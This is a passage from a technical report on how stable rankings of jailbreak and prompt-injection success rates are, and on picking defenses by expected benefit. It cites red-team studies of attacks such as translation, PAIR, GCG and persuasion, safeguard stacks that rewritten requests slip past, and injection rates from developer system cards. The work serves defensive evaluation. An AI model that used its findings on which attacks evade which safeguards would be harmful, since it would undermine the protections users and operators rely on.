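Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. If 240 of the team's 300 pairs are concordant and 60 are discordant, tau is 0.6. Some studies instead report Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

Tau gives every pair the same weight, but the team cares much more about a swap between fifth and sixth place than one between 20th and 21st. For a single pair with true rates $p_1 > p_2$ and $n$ independent goals in each category, the chance of getting the order right is about

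$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a bell-curve variable falls less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. A tie counts as half right. With 100 goals each, true rates of 30% and 27% come out in the right order about 68% of the time, and rates of 30% and 20% about 95% of the time. If the true rates of the team's fifth and sixth categories were exactly 34% and 33%, the scan would order them correctly only 56% of the time.

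It is easier to rank two attack success rates correctly than to show that the difference between them is statistically significant. With 100 goals each, a significance test would detect the difference between 30% and 20% only a little more than a third of the time.

The simplest measure for the shortlist is how many categories appear in the top five of both scans. The table gives approximate averages of this count for 25 categories with a standard error of four points, assuming the true rates follow a bell curve. Two unrelated rankings would share one top-five category on average.

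| Standard deviation of true rates | Tau between two scans | Categories in both top fives | Categories in one scan's top five that belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.23 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 points | 0.42 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 points | 0.66 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The first row matches the shrinkage example in the previous section. In that case, about half of the five fixes would go to the wrong categories, even with a perfect judge.

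A team with only one scan can estimate the scan's stability by randomly splitting each category's goals into two halves and calculating the success rate for each half. If the two sets of rates correlate at $r$, two full scans would correlate at about $2r/(1+r)$. This check measures only sampling error, because both halves use the same judge, the same templates and the same person's idea of what belongs in the category.

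### Confidence sets for ranks

Statisticians can also put an interval around a rank. They first compute a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of rates. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of a pair "resolved" if this interval excludes zero. A category's best possible rank is one plus the number of categories resolved above it, and its worst is the total number of categories minus the number resolved below it.

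*csranks* (2024) describes a software package that computes confidence sets for ranks, and demonstrates it on mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of students. The United Kingdom ranked 13th, with a 95% confidence set from 7th to 23rd. That set is marginal, meaning it is valid for one country chosen in advance. Simultaneous sets cover every country at once. Germany's runs from 7th to 24th, while Mexico's and Chile's contain only two ranks each. Ranks are least certain in the middle of the list because many countries there have similar scores.

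The team needs simultaneous sets for the same reason it had to correct for all 300 pairs. With that correction, the fifth category is clearly above only those at 12% or less and clearly below only those at 60% or more. If one category scored 62% and eight scored 12% or less, the fifth category's true rank could be anywhere from 2nd to 17th. By the same method, 17 categories could still be in the true top five.

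The Bonferroni correction makes these sets somewhat wider than necessary. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) derives such sets from Tukey's test, a standard procedure for comparing all pairs of averages. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) includes a version for small counts, based on Clopper-Pearson intervals, and applies it to votes for political parties.

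A set of possible ranks from 2nd to 17th doesn't help the team much in choosing five fixes, so it may prefer a probability. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) examines a well-known list of security risks. It combines expert votes (three-quarters of the weight) with incident data (one quarter) and repeats the ranking over many plausible values of both. The share of repeats in which a risk ranks in the top three estimates its probability of belonging there. The team could likewise repeat its ranking over plausible success rates to estimate each category's chance of being in the top five.

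### An attack that ranks first and last

These methods deal with chance. Changing the judge can alter the rankings far more than chance does, and Nguyen and colleagues provide the most extreme example. They ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B) with the same 50 AdvBench goals. Their three judges were a search for refusal phrases, the trained classifier from Yangsibo Huang's team, and a larger Qwen3 model using the StrongREJECT rubric. The table averages the success rates over the three models.

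| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Rewriting | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| AutoDAN | 63% | 7% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14% | 1% | 15% |

The translation attack, which uses languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, ranks first with the phrase search and last with the Qwen3 judge. Of the 28 pairs of attacks, seven are in the same order under both judges, 20 are in opposite orders and one is tied. Kendall's tau is therefore −13/28, or −0.46 (−0.47 with the usual adjustment for ties), so reversing the phrase-search ranking would bring it closer to the Qwen3 ranking. Without the translation attack, tau is still −0.29.

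The phrase search is a weak judge, but it doesn't explain all the disagreement between the rankings. The classifier's ranking also disagrees with the Qwen3 judge's, with a tau of −0.46, and agrees fairly well with the phrase search's, at 0.64. The classifier found no successes in 150 DeepInception cases, where the Qwen3 judge found 56, but it isn't simply the stricter of the two.

The study has no independent human labels for the full table, so it can't establish which ranking is right. For translation, though, the Qwen3 judge is probably much closer. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to that attack and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Persuasion's first place is less certain, because the same large Qwen3 model wrote the persuasive prompts. (It also guided PAIR, which came only sixth under its own verdicts.)

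Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once and did no significance tests. Chance can't explain a fall from 144 successes to 4 in the same 150 cases, but it could easily reverse the order of DeepInception and AutoDAN, which had 56 and 55 successes with the Qwen3 judge.

The budgets were also unequal. Rewriting, in which the target model rephrases the request, could use up to 25 responses per goal, while DeepInception got one. With those budgets and the Qwen3 judge, rewriting led on Vicuna by 64% to 32%. In a follow-up that allowed each attack up to five responses, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. Both gaps are more than three standard errors wide. However, the follow-up also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not fully explain the reversal. Changing a budget that both attacks share can also reverse their order, as the curves for ADV-LLM and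 text augmentation showed earlier.

### The same results give a stable ranking of models

Vicuna is the most vulnerable model under all three judges, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Llama 2. Averaged over the eight attacks, the attack success rates for these models, in that order, are 87%, 74% and 45% with the phrase search, 28%, 18% and 15% with the classifier, and 47%, 23% and 10% with the Qwen3 judge.

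To see how one set of responses can give a stable order of models and an unstable order of attacks, write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the errors in two measured rates. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (e_A - e_B).$$

If two measured attack success rates are off by the same amount, their order doesn't change. The order reverses only if error raises the truly lower rate relative to the higher one by more than the true gap between them.

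With the Qwen3 judge as the reference, persuasion beats translation by 50 points. The phrase search adds 93 points to translation and only nine to persuasion, and that 84-point difference puts persuasion 34 points behind. The phrase search also makes large errors on the models, adding 50.3 points to Qwen3-8B and 39.5 to Vicuna, but these errors differ by only 10.8 points, so Vicuna keeps some of its 24-point lead.

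Each model faced the same eight attacks, so each model's average contains a similar mixture of judge errors. An attack that produces odd responses has its own judge error, which does not cancel when attacks are compared with each other.

### Where rankings have been stable

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) found the same kind of cancellation when changing the judge's instructions. Six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers under 12 prompts that defined harm in the same way but were worded differently. The table compares the prompts that gave DeepSeek V3 its lowest and highest rates.

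| Model | Lowest prompt for DeepSeek V3 | Highest prompt for DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The more severe prompt nearly triples DeepSeek's attack success rate, but the ranking doesn't change because the prompt raises most of the rates together. Across all pairs of prompts, the mean tau was 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.96.

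The unstable pairs were mostly in the middle of the ranking. Zhang resampled the goals 1,000 times and found that GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed order between at least two of the 12 prompts in 83.6% of resamples. This figure makes the order look less stable than it is, because a resample counts even if only one prompt reverses the order. In the original results, GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine prompts and the lower rate under two, and the models tied under one.

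The top of the list was very stable, with DeepSeek V3 least safe under every prompt. The order at the bottom is less secure, though Zhang describes it as equally stable. MiniMax M2 was safest under 11 of the 12 prompts and tied with GPT-4.1 under the other, but the two models changed order between prompts in 51.5% of resamples.

Using one judge model throughout probably helped keep the rankings stable. When Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, the mean tau fell to 0.74. A single judge may also favor or penalize one model's style however its instructions are worded, so rewording them wouldn't reveal the bias. This is a risk here because Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its own answers as well as the other models'.

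Rankings of models can stay similar even with a crude judge. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, ranked 79 models twice, once with a search for refusal phrases and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.87. If the rates roughly follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.69, so the two judges would order about one pair of models in six differently, or nearly 500 of the 3,081 pairs. Even so, either judge would work well for separating the safest quarter of models from the most vulnerable quarter.

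This agreement doesn't mean the phrase search labels individual responses well. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models with their PandaGuard framework and found that a similar phrase search agreed with three language model judges only slightly more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement). A phrase search can still rank models reasonably well if its error rates are similar for all of them.

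The choice of attack prompts can also have little effect on rankings. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark by running attacks on four small models and keeping the 500 prompts that broke the most models. They then rebuilt it in five ways and ranked ten other models each time. Kendall's tau with the original ranking ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.89. The lowest value came from a version that shared no prompts with the original, where only four of the 45 model pairs reversed.

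That is good evidence that a ranking of models can stay the same when the prompts change. But every version used the same 200 HarmBench goals, attack methods and judge, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold if those changed too.

Tuning attacks on a model can create an error that other models don't share. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* bars any model that helped create or tune the attacks from its ranking, since the chosen settings would probably work unusually well on that model. It kept both the model and the attack in one case where the overlap was noticed after testing. The problem seems smaller for other models in the same family. When *Jailbreak Distillation* removed the Llama or Gemma models from its construction process, success rates on other models from those families changed by at most 1.6 points, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

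### Large gaps survive and small ones don't

In the original *Jailbreak Distillation* benchmark, 32 of the 45 pairs of models had confidence intervals that didn't overlap, so most of the ranking was easy to reproduce. The gaps between models can shrink when a benchmark's prompts succeed too often. When the researchers chose prompts more evenly across goals, the average success rate fell from 82% to 73%, but the number of pairs whose intervals didn't overlap rose from 32 to 38.

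*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) finds a similar pattern in ordinary software security. It ranks fixes by how much expected danger each removes, and the ranking is unstable only in the middle, where the values are close together. The team's cutoff is at the fifth of 25 categories, so it could also fall among closely spaced values.

Attacks can rank in the same order on two models, but the order is less secure where their success rates are close. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that adaptive tree search had the highest success rate against all three models tested, at 5% to 9% of attempts. On Fable 5, it was clearly stronger than a single persuasive message, which succeeded in only 0.42% of attempts. On Fable 5.1, the single message succeeded in 7.63% of attempts, within about a percentage point of tree search. Monteuuis and colleagues also found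 that their configurations kept the same order across random seeds, though on a very small test set.

An attack's average success rate can stay steady while the goals it succeeds on change. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), three runs of an attack on the same undefended model agreed only moderately on which goals succeeded, with an average correlation of 0.62. Regrading identical responses gave a correlation of 0.93, so most of the disagreement came from randomness in the attack. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) ranked nine attacks separately for each goal under two definitions of risk, one of which accounted for defenses. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.59 to 0.79, depending on the model. The strongest attack on average may therefore not be the best one to use when testing a particular goal.

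### Rankings after a new training run

A team that spends months on fixes also needs its ranking to apply to the next version of the model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* with 150 models of one billion parameters each. They pretrained three models separately on each of 25 sets of pretraining data (the text from which a model first learns language). From each of these 75 models they then made two safety-trained versions, using the same examples in a different order.

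They compared 91 attack templates on these models. In 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, the same template had the highest success rate on both models. The figure was 27% for pairs from separate runs on the same data. The table shows how often two templates ranked in opposite order on the two models in a pair.

| Lead on one model | Reversed, same pretraining run | Reversed, new run on the same data |
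|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 points | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| More than 20 points | 0.05% | 8.9% |

Every model received the same prompts, so new goals can't explain these reversals. Each template had only five to 24 prompts, but this was true for both kinds of pair, and models that shared a pretraining run rarely disagreed about which template was ahead when the lead was large. A ranking of attacks seems to depend heavily on chance differences between pretraining runs, which testing one model more thoroughly can't reveal.

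For a real product, this suggests a ranking is more likely to hold if the next version starts from the same pretrained model than if the developer pretrains a new one. The 67% may still be too high for a real update, because developers change the safety data as well as its order. Nobody has repeated the experiment on models close to the size of commercial ones. The main judge also missed many refusals, and correcting for this lowered the average success rate from 53% to 28%. However, human labels on four of the models showed the same pattern, so the judge's errors probably didn't cause it.

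### How much evidence is there for categories?

If the team's 25 categories are types of attack, the work of Nguyen and Chang applies fairly directly, and its results aren't encouraging. There is little direct evidence if the categories are types of harm, such as phishing or self-harm.

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* is one of the few studies with a significance test across harm categories. A Friedman test, which checks whether some items tend to rank higher than others across repeated comparisons, gave a p-value below 0.001 for six categories. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the test doesn't show which categories rank highest. The judge's labels are also a concern because they matched those of human experts only 72% of the time on average, ranging from 20% to 100% across combinations of attack and model.

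*ECHO* (2026) reports that six HarmBench categories rank in a stable order across several open models, and attributes this order mostly to the type of harm. But every model received the same goals. If the cybercrime goals are easy, cybercrime will rank high on every model, and it could rank lower with a different set of cybercrime goals. Agreement between models therefore can't resolve Chouldechova and colleagues' objection about uncalibrated goals.

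The ranking can also depend on how serious an answer must be to count. Among the seven broad categories in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, at 18.3%, but the highest rate of unsafe answers that someone could readily act on, at 13.3%. The category therefore ranks last or first depending on which rate a team uses. The seven rates for unsafe answers also span only about five points, so a scan with 100 goals per category would probably change their order even if the team used the same measure.

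Zhang's judge prompts affected some harm categories far more than others, as the table shows.

| HarmBench category | Goals | Average rate | Difference between highest and lowest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
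| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

Copyright could come out far ahead of cybercrime or close to it, depending on how someone phrased the judge's instructions. Since copyright makes up a quarter of the goals, it can also account for most of the movement in the overall rates. The other six categories were much steadier, though several have such low rates that they had little room to move. (The averages in this table imply an overall rate of 9.4%, while the model results average 12.2%, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

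Shen and colleagues also found that judges agreed more about sexual content and harassment than about malware and economic harm. They used only ten goals in each category. Testing 49 models makes the average for those ten goals very precise, but it can't show whether ten other goals would put the categories in the same order.

Repeating the scan with a new list of goals for each harm category and counting how many of the top five remain would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published that experiment. The garak study by Erez and colleagues is the closest to the team's situation, but it compared judges, not lists of goals.

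Rankings of harm categories are likely to be less stable than rankings of models. Models in a benchmark usually share the same goals, templates and judge, so many of the errors cancel when the models are compared. Harm categories are tested on the same model, but their goals differ, the judge may make different mistakes on them, and a scanner may use different templates for each. A tau of 0.89 between rankings of models is therefore weak evidence about the stability of the team's list.

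The team can run a small version of the missing experiment itself. It could take the ten categories nearest the cutoff, have someone who hasn't seen the original goals write 100 new ones for each, and test them with the same templates and judge, for a total of 1,000 attempts. It could also rescore the original responses with a second judge, which requires no new attempts. If a category's rate changes by much more than sampling error when only the author of its goals changes, its rank depends on who wrote the goals.

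## From a ranking to a choice of defenses

A ranking of vulnerabilities can be perfectly accurate and still put the wrong fix first. The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attacks work. A team choosing fixes also needs to know how often people attempt those attacks, how much harm a success does, and how much of the problem a fix would remove. The expected benefit of a fix combines all of these:

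$$B = E \times \text{ASR} \times S \times m - C.$$

- $E$ is exposure, the number of attempts the team expects in that category over some period.
- $S$ is severity, the harm done by one successful attempt.
- $m$ is the share of successes that the mitigation would prevent.
- $C$ is the cost of the mitigation in the same units as the harm. It includes engineering time, slower responses and harmless requests that the system now refuses.

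Suppose categories A and B each get 1,000 attack attempts a month, a successful attack does the same harm in either, and both fixes take the same engineering time. The product also receives 100,000 harmless requests a month. The fix for A would wrongly refuse 200 of them, and the fix for B would wrongly refuse 800. The team considers 20 wrongful refusals as bad as one successful attack.

| | Category A | Category B |
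|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 30% | 20% |
| Successes per month | 300 | 200 |
| Share removed by the fix | one fifth | three fifths |
| Successes prevented | 60 | 120 |
| Cost of refused requests | 10 | 40 |
| Net benefit | 50 | 80 |

The fix for category B is better, although category A has the higher attack success rate. The category B fix would stop being the better choice only if it refused more than 1,400 harmless requests a month.

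The exposure and the rate have to use the same unit. If $E$ counts single attempts, the team needs ASR@1. If $E$ counts attackers who each try 20 times, it needs ASR@20. The share of successes that a defense removes also depends on the unit. For goals where each attempt works 30% of the time, a filter that stops 80% of successful attempts at random lowers ASR@1 from 30% to 6%, but ASR@20 only from almost 100% to 71%.

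When the categories are types of attack, the benefits of separate fixes also can't simply be added together, because an attacker can switch to another type. Suppose attack A works on 30 of 100 goals, attack B works on 20, and 15 of these goals are vulnerable to both. Blocking A entirely would protect only 15 of its 30 goals from an attacker who tries both, because B still works on the other 15.

### When a ranking error is cheap

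If two categories have the same exposure, severity and cost to fix, and their fixes stop the same share of successful attacks, the loss from fixing the wrong one depends only on how far their true success rates differ. Suppose the team's fifth and sixth categories have true rates of 34% and 33%, each gets 1,000 attempts a month, and either fix would stop half the successful attacks in its category. Fixing the sixth instead of the fifth would prevent 165 successful attacks a month instead of 170.

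Misordering two categories does more harm when the gap between their attack success rates is larger, but a scan is less likely to misorder them. With 100 goals per category and success rates near 30%, a scan misorders two categories three points apart about 32% of the time, for an average loss of about one point. It misorders categories ten points apart about 5% of the time, for an average loss of half a point. The average loss is largest, about 1.1 points, when the gap is around five points.

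The same reasoning applies to the whole list. The table extends the earlier calculation of how many top-five picks are correct, with an average true rate of 20%.

| Standard deviation of true rates | Correct picks in the top five | Average true rate, best five | Average true rate, five picked by the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.5 | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| 5 points | 3.1 | 26.7% | 25.3% |
| 10 points | 3.9 | 33.5% | 32.5% |

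In the middle row, about two of the five picks are wrong, but the average true rate of the five categories is only 1.4 points below the best possible. Five categories picked at random would average 20%, so picking by the scan gives almost four fifths of the possible improvement over random picks. This is a good reason to act on imperfect rates. A team that waits for a statistically certain ranking leaves every weakness open, mostly to settle near-ties.

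### When a ranking error is expensive

That argument covers sampling error, but a biased judge can do much more harm, because it can misorder categories whose true rates are far apart. In the earlier example, false positives raised a category's measured rate from a true 20% to 34%. If the team fixes that category instead of one with a true rate of 30%, it addresses a true rate ten points lower than it could have, and a larger scan won't correct the mistake. If nearly all of a category's measured successes are judge errors, fixing it prevents almost no successful attacks.

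Rare, severe harms are another exception. A category with no successes in 100 goals ranks last in the scan, but its true rate could still be 3%. If one success there did 100 times as much harm as one in the fifth category, 1,000 attempts could do up to 3,000 units of harm, compared with 340 for the same number of attempts in the fifth category.

It also matters whether the team can undo the choice. It can reverse a system prompt change in minutes, but it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Kaur turns this into a required strength of evidence. Let $L$ be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Deployment makes sense only if the test multiplies those odds by at most

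$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

If an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay, and the odds of danger start out even, the test has to cut those odds a hundredfold. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with that much confidence takes 915 prompts without a single harmful response. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204, and 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097. A scan with 100 goals per category can guide a list of reversible fixes, but it is far too small to justify a release by this standard.

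### How much does a defense remove?

The share removed, $m$, is often the least certain part of the formula, and it can depend heavily on the attack. For example, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B by attacking each one with 100 harmful goals. One attack was a genetic search, which recombines sentences that frame the request until the model complies. In the other, a language model uses the target's replies to rewrite the prompt.

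| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Scrambled copies of the prompt, with a vote | 65% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard classifier is by far the best of these defenses against the genetic search, removing 96% of successes. Against the rewriting attack, it removes only about an eighth, and the system prompt, which did nothing against the genetic search, works best. The rewriting attack had about one thirtieth of the genetic search's budget, which explains why most of its success rates are lower, but not why it got past the guard more often. The researchers think the guard recognizes the genetic search's framing sentences as a jailbreak but classifies the rewritten requests as harmless.

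The share of prompts that a filter blocks is a poor substitute for $m$. On Llama 2, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

### Do two defenses fail on the same attacks?

Teams often stack defenses in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same prompts, and their mistakes have correlation $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

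$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

When two filters each let through 20% of attacks, 4% get past both if the filters' mistakes are unrelated, but 13.6% do if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.6. This seems like a reason to measure these correlations and avoid pairing defenses that miss many of the same attacks.

In the layered-safeguards study, the correlations for the 15 pairs without the guard classifier were between 0.49 and 0.65. Two defenses can appear to share a weakness even when neither has any effect, since repeated attacks on the undefended model correlated at 0.62. No pair exceeded that baseline by more than 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates behind it.

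Much of the apparent overlap arose because some goals were easy to achieve whatever defense was in place. Adjusting for this cut the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17. Anyone claiming that two defenses overlap should therefore first run the same attack several times with no defense. Two runs aren't enough, since on Llama 2 the baseline was 0.50 after two runs and 0.30 after three. The study shows that this kind of test can't be used to identify which defenses duplicate each other, but it doesn't show that the defenses fail independently.

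Another problem with using these correlations is that the formula applies only when both defenses face the same prompts, and the researchers optimized a new attack for each defense. When they did give all the defenses the same 800 prompts, two of the defenses had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything.

Testing the assembled system avoids these problems. The harmless requests in this table were matched to the harmful goals by topic, so refusal rates would be lower for ordinary traffic.

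| System | Successful attacks (genetic search) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard classifier alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard classifier made no detectable difference to the attack success rate but more than tripled the refusals of harmless requests. From results for the separate parts, the researchers expected the six safeguards to let through 47% of attacks without the classifier and to refuse 60% of harmless requests with it. The actual rates were ten and 23 points higher, respectively. The safeguards interact, because some of them change the prompt or response that the next one receives.

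The experiments used two older open models with about seven billion parameters each, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a commercial system. But a commercial system probably also needs to be tested in its assembled form.

### Comparing combinations fairly

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared 19 attacks and 15 defenses under more even conditions than most studies use. Attacks of the same kind got the same number of queries to the target for each goal, such as 36 for attacks that disguise the request and 80 for those that use a second language model, so an attack with more variants got fewer repeats of each. An attack counted as succeeding on a goal if any query worked. They also measured how each defense affected the quality of ordinary answers.

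No single defense was best on every measure, so they recommended three combinations: one for security, one for answer quality and one for limited memory. They chose the combinations using Vicuna and GPT-3.5 for the attacks, then tested them on newer models with HarmBench goals. The last three columns give the results for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Priority | Size of the defense models | Added delay | Average cut in ASR | Change in answer quality | Harmless requests refused |
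|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 seconds | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Answer quality | 35.1 billion parameters | 0.48 seconds | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Memory | 7.1 billion parameters | none | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |

The combination that least reduces the model's usefulness to users depends on the measure. The memory-saving combination lowers answer quality the most, as judged by a language model, but it refuses only three of the 250 prompts in XSTest, which are safe but resemble unsafe ones. Each of the other combinations refuses about 20.

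Suppose a product receives 10,000 borderline harmless requests a month, like those in XSTest, and 500 attacks that would otherwise succeed. Going by the table, the security combination would stop 48 more attacks than the memory-saving one but refuse 640 more harmless requests. On those two measures, the security combination is worth choosing if one successful attack is worse than refusing about 13 harmless requests.

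The average cut in ASR can mislead because Luo and Han calculate the percentage cut for each attack and then average the percentages. If a defense lowers one attack from 10% to zero and another from 100% to 50%, the average cut is 75%, but the total number of successes falls by only about 55% if both attacks are tried equally often. To estimate $m$, a team should weight each attack by how often it expects people to use that attack.

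They also chose their five representative attacks by how well the attacks worked on undefended models, so they could have missed attacks that work especially well against a particular defense. In general, success rates on fixed attacks can understate how often an attacker who adapts to the defense will succeed.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, contains some of the most detailed rates of this kind. Many concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the chance of a successful injection against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15.

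Another test gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on those same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning turned on. Probes are detectors that look for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
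|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 has the second-lowest attack success rate against the earlier attacker and the highest against the stronger one. The probes change the order again, because they remove 80% of the successes against Opus 5 but only 19% of those against Sonnet 5. With probes, Fable 5.1 replaces Sonnet 5 as the safest of the four models.

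The probes look much less effective against a persistent attacker. With the probes turned on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 35 to 40 of the 40 scenarios, depending on the model. Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real conditions, because real attackers can rarely train on the exact system they will face or make 200 attempts unnoticed.

An attack success rate can also lead a team to fix the wrong component. When a safety filter detects a risky cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. All of the stronger attacker's successes came from Opus 4.8's answers, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A team that saw only the 56.9% success rate might retrain Fable 5.1, when replacing Opus 4.8 as the fallback would be a better first step.

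Anthropic gives margins of error for some results, such as a harmless-response rate of 94.67% ± 0.73% on single harmful requests, but not in the prompt injection tables. The 8,000 attempts in the coding test cover only 40 scenarios. The earlier attacker succeeded in 31 of them against Fable 5.1, which gives a Wilson interval of about 62% to 88% even if the scenarios were a random sample. Anthropic acknowledges noise in one comparison, where two attempts out of 2,800 succeeded against one model and five against another.

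Small scenario counts can make a defense look better or worse than it is. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a test where the model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% with one attempt. By the 200th attempt, it was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's September test of the same kind had 14 scenarios. If the February test did too, the safeguards' apparent benefit comes from three scenarios, a difference that could easily be chance.

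OpenAI publishes similar figures as robustness rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. If each indirect injection independently had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

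In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate an interval.

### Do severity scores and release decisions use the rate?

Microsoft's documentation puts the ASR at the center of its advice on whether a system is ready to deploy. Most other schemes for ranking vulnerabilities use other criteria. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use for ordinary software, rates how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, but has no field for a measured success rate. The analysis of the OWASP list discussed earlier combined expert votes with incident data. Official guidance that ties a release to a particular ASR is hard to find.

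In a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The sum of these scores gives a severity level from 0 to 4. Reliability counts indirectly, since a jailbreak gets a lower score if an expert has to pick out the few useful outputs.

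One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak is at level 0, even though its attack success rate could be the same as before.

Anthropic also cited capability when it explained its safeguards for Fable 5.1. The model had become better at hacking, so as a precaution Anthropic set the cybersecurity filters to block some harmless requests. In the benefit formula, a more capable model raises $S$, which can justify a larger $C$ even if the ASR stays the same.

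### A decision procedure, with a budget

The team with 25 attack categories can use its attack success rates to decide which categories to investigate further, and then choose fixes by expected benefit. One way to do this has six steps.

1. **Set the decision and the thresholds.** The team will fix five categories. It will ship a fix only if the fix removes at least a third of successes and refuses no more than 2% of harmless requests on related topics. It also lists the categories in which a single verified success would require a fix, whatever the rate.
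2. **Screen broadly.** It tests 100 goals in each category, using the same five templates throughout. Suppose two categories come out at 62% and 55%, ten fall between 22% and 41%, and thirteen are at 21% or below. The first two are clearly high, which leaves three places for the ten in the middle.
3. **Spend further tests near the cutoff.** The team writes 150 new goals for each of those ten categories. Spreading the same 1,500 attempts over all 25 would leave a standard error of almost six points on a 30% rate, instead of less than four.
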